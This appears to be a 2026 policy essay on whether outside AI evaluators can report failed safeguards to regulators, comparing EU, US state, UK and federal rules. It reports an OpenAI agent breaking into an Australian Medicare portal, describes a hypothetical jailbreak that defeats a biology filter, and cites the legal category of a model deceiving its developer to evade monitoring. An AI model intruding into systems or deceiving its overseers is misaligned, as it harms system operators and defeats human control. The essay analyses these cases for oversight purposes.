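Trump called the voluntary accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the promises into law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

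According to thezvi, OpenAI presented its November agreements with four assessors as fulfilling the accord. Apollo Research's terms show how much a government could miss by relying on the public reports. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A CAISI official could therefore learn from Apollo's report that something was missing, but would have to ask OpenAI what it was.

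### The European Union

Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. Models with systemic risk are the most capable ones, whose failures could affect public health, safety or society across the EU. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers who sign the accompanying code of practice get less paperwork and more legal certainty.

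The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out in detail how to meet these duties. Signing is optional, and developers can show compliance with the Act in other ways. The Code also states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

#### Whether outside evaluation is compulsory

Accounts differ on whether the EU requires outside evaluation, and so do the Act and the Code. The Act requires developers to evaluate their models, including by attacking them, but recital 114, in its explanatory introduction, allows either internal or independent external testing.

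The Code is stricter. Under Appendix 3.5, a signatory must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk separately, as part of the full risk assessment before release. The systemic risks always include these four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. A developer that hired only a biology laboratory would still need outside evaluations of the other three.

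One of the two exceptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed and found acceptable. The new model mustn't score materially higher on relevant tests or create a materially different way of causing harm. A cut-down version of last year's flagship might qualify, but a new flagship that was much better at biology wouldn't.

The other exception applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the added uncertainty from the missing evaluation when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

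Outside evaluation is therefore the rule for a signatory's new frontier model. Developers that haven't signed have more freedom. Meta, for instance, declined to sign in July 2025 and has to satisfy the AI Office by other means. It would probably still need a good explanation for using no outside evaluators, because the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* calls them a key element in assessing and reducing systemic risks.

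The Code also says that evaluators should get adequate access, information and time, and gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. The 20 days are not a fixed minimum, but SecureBio's four days with OpenAI's Astra model would be hard to defend by that measure.

Evaluators must be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. The AI Office is developing a system to score their independence and qualifications, and discussed it with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The Office will need to decide when a fee makes an evaluator dependent, since one that gets 2% of its income from a developer is far less dependent than one that gets 60%. Accenture's sales partnership with Anthropic would be a good test of the scoring.

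#### What the AI Office receives

A signatory must give the AI Office a report on each new model by the time it goes on the market. The report must explain why the signatory considers the risks acceptable, and whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision to proceed. It must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The signatory may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it, so officials should see much more than readers of a system card.

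Developers must also include the outside evaluators' own reports in the file, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. A developer with a restrictive contract could therefore leave out an embarrassing report. It would still have to disclose the test result, but officials might never read the evaluator's explanation of why the result was alarming. The AI Office could solve this by treating any contract that stops an evaluator from sending its report to a regulator as a failure to follow the Code.

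Evaluators have one narrow way to report directly to the AI Office. A developer can either describe the access and resources it gave them or arrange for them to send this information to the Office themselves. In the second case, an evaluator that had too little time could say so in its own words.

The timing is a bigger weakness. The report isn't due until the model goes on the market, and a developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 business days later. It must first send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding, but the detailed results and the outside evaluators' reports can come later with the full version. Officials might therefore read about a failed safeguard three weeks after the public started using the model.

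Serious incidents have shorter deadlines, which start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

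The developer must also report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the incident. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

#### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office couldn't enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to demand information, access models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Act, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

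These powers should make developers take the reports seriously. But an order to withdraw a model works much better when the model runs on the developer's own computers than when people can download it, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires developers to hire an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that both states already require safety frameworks and system cards, and presents the regular use of independent evaluators as an addition to those requirements.

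SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their own risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to involve any.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The term covers four situations:

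- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

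The list doesn't include safeguard failures that occur in tests. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, so an evaluator could too if its contract allowed it, but the same definition of an incident would apply.

New York's definition of a reportable incident largely follows California's, but developers there will have only 72 hours to report one. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. California can impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York has the same limit for a first violation but can impose up to $3 million for later ones. Neither law lets the state block a model's release.

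California's strongest tool against a developer that hides a failed test is probably SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer advertised its biological safeguards as effective when it knew they had failed, the attorney general could seek a penalty. The penalty would be for the misleading claim, although releasing the model might also be a violation if it broke the developer's own published framework.

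### A failed safeguard four days before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Friday. On the Monday before, the biology evaluator it hired finds a jailbreak that produces usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus in seven out of ten attempts. Nobody outside has used the model yet, and nobody has been hurt. The developer has agreements with AISI and CAISI, has signed the EU Code and the White House accord, and is large enough for both state laws to apply. Under its contract, the evaluator may tell only the developer.

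| Where | Who must hear of the failure | Who must tell them | How soon | Who can delay the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Nobody in government; AISI may find the flaw itself | Nobody | No deadline | The developer |
| US, CAISI agreements | Nobody, as far as the published terms show | Nobody | No deadline | The developer |
| US, White House accord | A committee of the developer's board | The evaluator and the internal safety teams | No deadline | The developer, including its board |
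| EU, under the Code | The AI Office | The developer, in its report on the model | By Friday, with details up to 15 business days later | The developer, which must wait if it judges the risk unacceptable; the AI Office can restrict the model if it learns in time |
| California | The public, in summary | The developer, in its report on the model | By Friday | The developer; the attorney general can seek penalties afterwards |
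| New York, from January 2027 | The public, in summary | The developer, in its report on the model | By Friday | The developer; the state can seek penalties afterwards |

An honest developer would postpone the launch under any of these systems. The differences matter when the developer and the evaluator disagree. Suppose the developer adds a filter on Wednesday that blocks the jailbreak, and the evaluator has until Thursday night to test it. The evaluator believes a reworded version of the attack would get through but can't prove it in time. The developer decides the risk is now acceptable.

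The EU Code gives the evaluator's view the most weight. The developer must leave a safety margin for tests that understate a danger and for people who get round its safeguards, and it must justify its decision in writing. But the developer still makes that decision, and the AI Office may not see the justification until the day the model is released. Before then, the evaluator can't contact anyone in government without breaking its contract.

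The evaluator could try to persuade the developer's board. If that failed, the evaluator could resign from the project, which might attract attention but would tell officials very little. Even the EU regulator, which has the power to act, would learn of the problem only by luck.

### The Medicare breach

When no reporting route has been settled in advance, a government can learn of an incident months late. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal holding data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

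The delay was harmful even if the breach's effects were minor. For about three months, Australian officials couldn't investigate the breach while the evidence was fresh, check the portal for other intruders or warn agencies with similar systems. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, the officials had no way of knowing that one of OpenAI's agents had already been inside one of their portals. They also had to trust that the effects were minor until they could check for themselves.

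Many of the existing rules wouldn't have helped. The portal breach injured nobody, so it probably falls outside California's definition of a critical safety incident, unless the agent also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. The EU Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives developers five days to report them after learning of their model's role. If OpenAI had known in June, it would have had to report a similar breach of an EU health service to the AI Office by early July at the latest.

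The AI Office is in Brussels, but the victim was in Canberra. A rule that sends every report to the developer's home regulator, or to the strictest one, can still leave the affected government uninformed. Developers should also have to notify the operator of any system their agent enters and the affected country's cybersecurity agency. Australia belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which could pass on warnings but exists mainly to improve testing methods. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a US-China hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

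Even if an outside evaluator like METR had been working at OpenAI in June and had seen the agent's logs, its confidentiality terms might have prevented it from telling Australia. Placing more evaluators at AI developers will help governments only if the evaluators are allowed to tell governments what they find.

### Proposals for direct reporting

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed the most detailed plan yet from the head of a frontier developer. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, summarises the plan's five principles, three of which would change how findings reach regulators.

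First, developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, not only before selling it. They would disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive material with independent evaluators, regulators or both. This would cover the Medicare breach, which a rule about product releases could easily miss. But if a developer could satisfy the law by showing the sensitive material only to an evaluator, the government would be no better informed than it is now.

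Second, government agencies or private organisations they license would test the models. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable, but it would have to follow a defined administrative process.

Third, every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators, who could be government employees or staff of licensed private organisations. Amodei's September essay had already listed incident reporting among their tasks. A government employee who found the failed biological safeguard could tell the regulator the same day. A private evaluator would need a law that set out whom to tell and how soon, and that stopped contracts from blocking the report.

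The plan also includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could be used to help build future ones. This would give findings more time to reach officials, but it wouldn't postpone Friday's public launch in the example. The government would have to use its blocking power to delay the launch.

Anthropic's earlier framework, from June 2026, would have developers report serious security incidents to an agency within 15 days, according to The Decoder. That is a long time for a fast-moving attack. The EU Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would be a better model, but findings that affect an imminent release should have a much shorter deadline.

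Amodei names CAISI as the kind of agency that could set safety thresholds and block models that failed to meet them. That would make CAISI a regulator with the power to act on what it finds, but developers may have been open with it partly because it couldn't punish them. American aviation handles a similar problem by having pilots send confidential safety reports to NASA, which can't penalise them, while the Federal Aviation Administration makes and enforces the rules. CAISI could likewise keep its advisory role while another agency received the compulsory reports.

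#### Whether Congress might act

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects this to change the prospects for AI laws. Trump opposes binding rules and could veto them. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so an override would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators even if every Democrat supported it.

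Wiblin sees some signs that compulsory incident reporting to Congress could win majorities of that size. Such reporting would be valuable after an incident like the Medicare breach, because committees can hold hearings and question executives. It would help much less in the four days before a release, since a committee can't order a company to fix a filter. Under a reporting law, urgent findings should therefore go to an agency, and Congress should receive regular reports on them.

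### Objections to direct reporting

#### Evaluators may lose access

Developers choose most of their evaluators, and few would be eager to invite one that had reported them to the government. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, staff might also be even more guarded with evaluators if anything they said could reach a regulator.

A legal duty to report findings would be safer for evaluators than a right to report them. When reporting is optional, it looks like a hostile act, and the developer can hire a more discreet evaluator next time. The developer would gain very little by switching if every qualified evaluator had to report the same kinds of findings.

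If outside testing is voluntary, a developer that fears a report can avoid it by not inviting evaluators. A duty on evaluators to report should therefore come with a duty on developers to have their models evaluated, which the EU Code imposes on its signatories and Amodei proposes for all frontier developers. The reporting duty should also be narrow. An evaluator might have to report a safeguard that failed against a catastrophic risk, or an agent that broke into an outside system, but not an engineer's private doubts about a manager.

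The EU Code gives outside evaluators some protection after a model's release. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the model. They must not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test it and publish their findings within certain rules, and they must not delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases. The section on testing before release contains no matching promise, although an evaluator's warning would be most useful then. The AI Office could fix this by extending the same protection to evaluators who report to it before a launch.

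#### Governments may leak or misuse findings

A government database of ways to make AI models help with biological weapons would be an obvious target for spies. Officials might also misuse the findings. A security agency that learned how to make a model hack into computers might keep the method for itself, and a minister might leak a bad result about a company that had criticised the government.

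The danger of a leak depends mostly on what the report contains. A regulator deciding whether to hold back a model needs to know how often the safeguards failed, such as in seven attempts out of ten, and in general terms what the model produced. It doesn't need the jailbreak or the instructions the model gave, which a few cleared specialists could examine on the developer's computers. The AI Act also requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential and protect them from attack, and California exempts incident reports under SB 53 from public records requests.

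Sending each report to the developer and the regulator at the same time would make it much harder for a security agency to exploit a flaw secretly, because the developer would already be working on a fix.

Some critics worry more about the power to block models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan does nothing to control the officials who would hold that power. He also thinks established developers would write the rules to keep others out. Hot Air argues that Anthropic's associates would end up auditing its competitors.

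An evaluator may be wrong or biased, which is a reason to limit what one evaluator or official can do alone. An evaluator's report could justify a short pause, perhaps ten business days, while a second team repeated the test. A longer ban would need published reasons, and the developer could appeal to a court. If the first evaluator was wrong, the developer would lose two weeks. That would hurt the developer in a competitive market, but it would do much less harm than releasing a model that helps people grow dangerous viruses.

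A duty to report is also harder to abuse than a power to block. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues oppose any new regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies, but they recommend giving the government and the public more insight into how developers automate AI research. Legislators who share their concerns could start with reporting and decide on blocking powers later.

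#### Nobody may read the reports

A regulator that receives hundreds of pages about every model could miss an important finding, but a small team should be able to handle the volume. If six developers each release five models a year, and two specialists need three weeks to read each model's report and check its main claims, the work comes to 180 person-weeks a year, or about four full-time staff. Hiring them would be harder, because developers and evaluators want the same specialists and can often pay more.

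Urgent findings need a separate form that a regulator can read in five minutes. The evaluator could use it to report what failed, how often, when the developer plans to release the model, and whether they think the release should wait.

Officials may learn little from the reports they read. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that any rules for risk reports could stop a determined company from gaming them. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, which he takes as a sign that a developer will submit one document for the law and use another "for real". A legal filing and an internal policy can serve different purposes, so having both isn't evidence of deception. But it is a good reason to send the regulator the evaluator's unedited report along with the developer's account, because differences between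 the two would show officials where to start asking questions.

A regulator can also ignore a warning it understands, especially if delaying a popular model would annoy ministers. The law could require it to acknowledge an urgent report within one working day and to record whether it acted and why. If the biology evaluator's warning reached the regulator on Monday and the model still came out on Friday, a court or legislative committee could find out who decided not to delay it.
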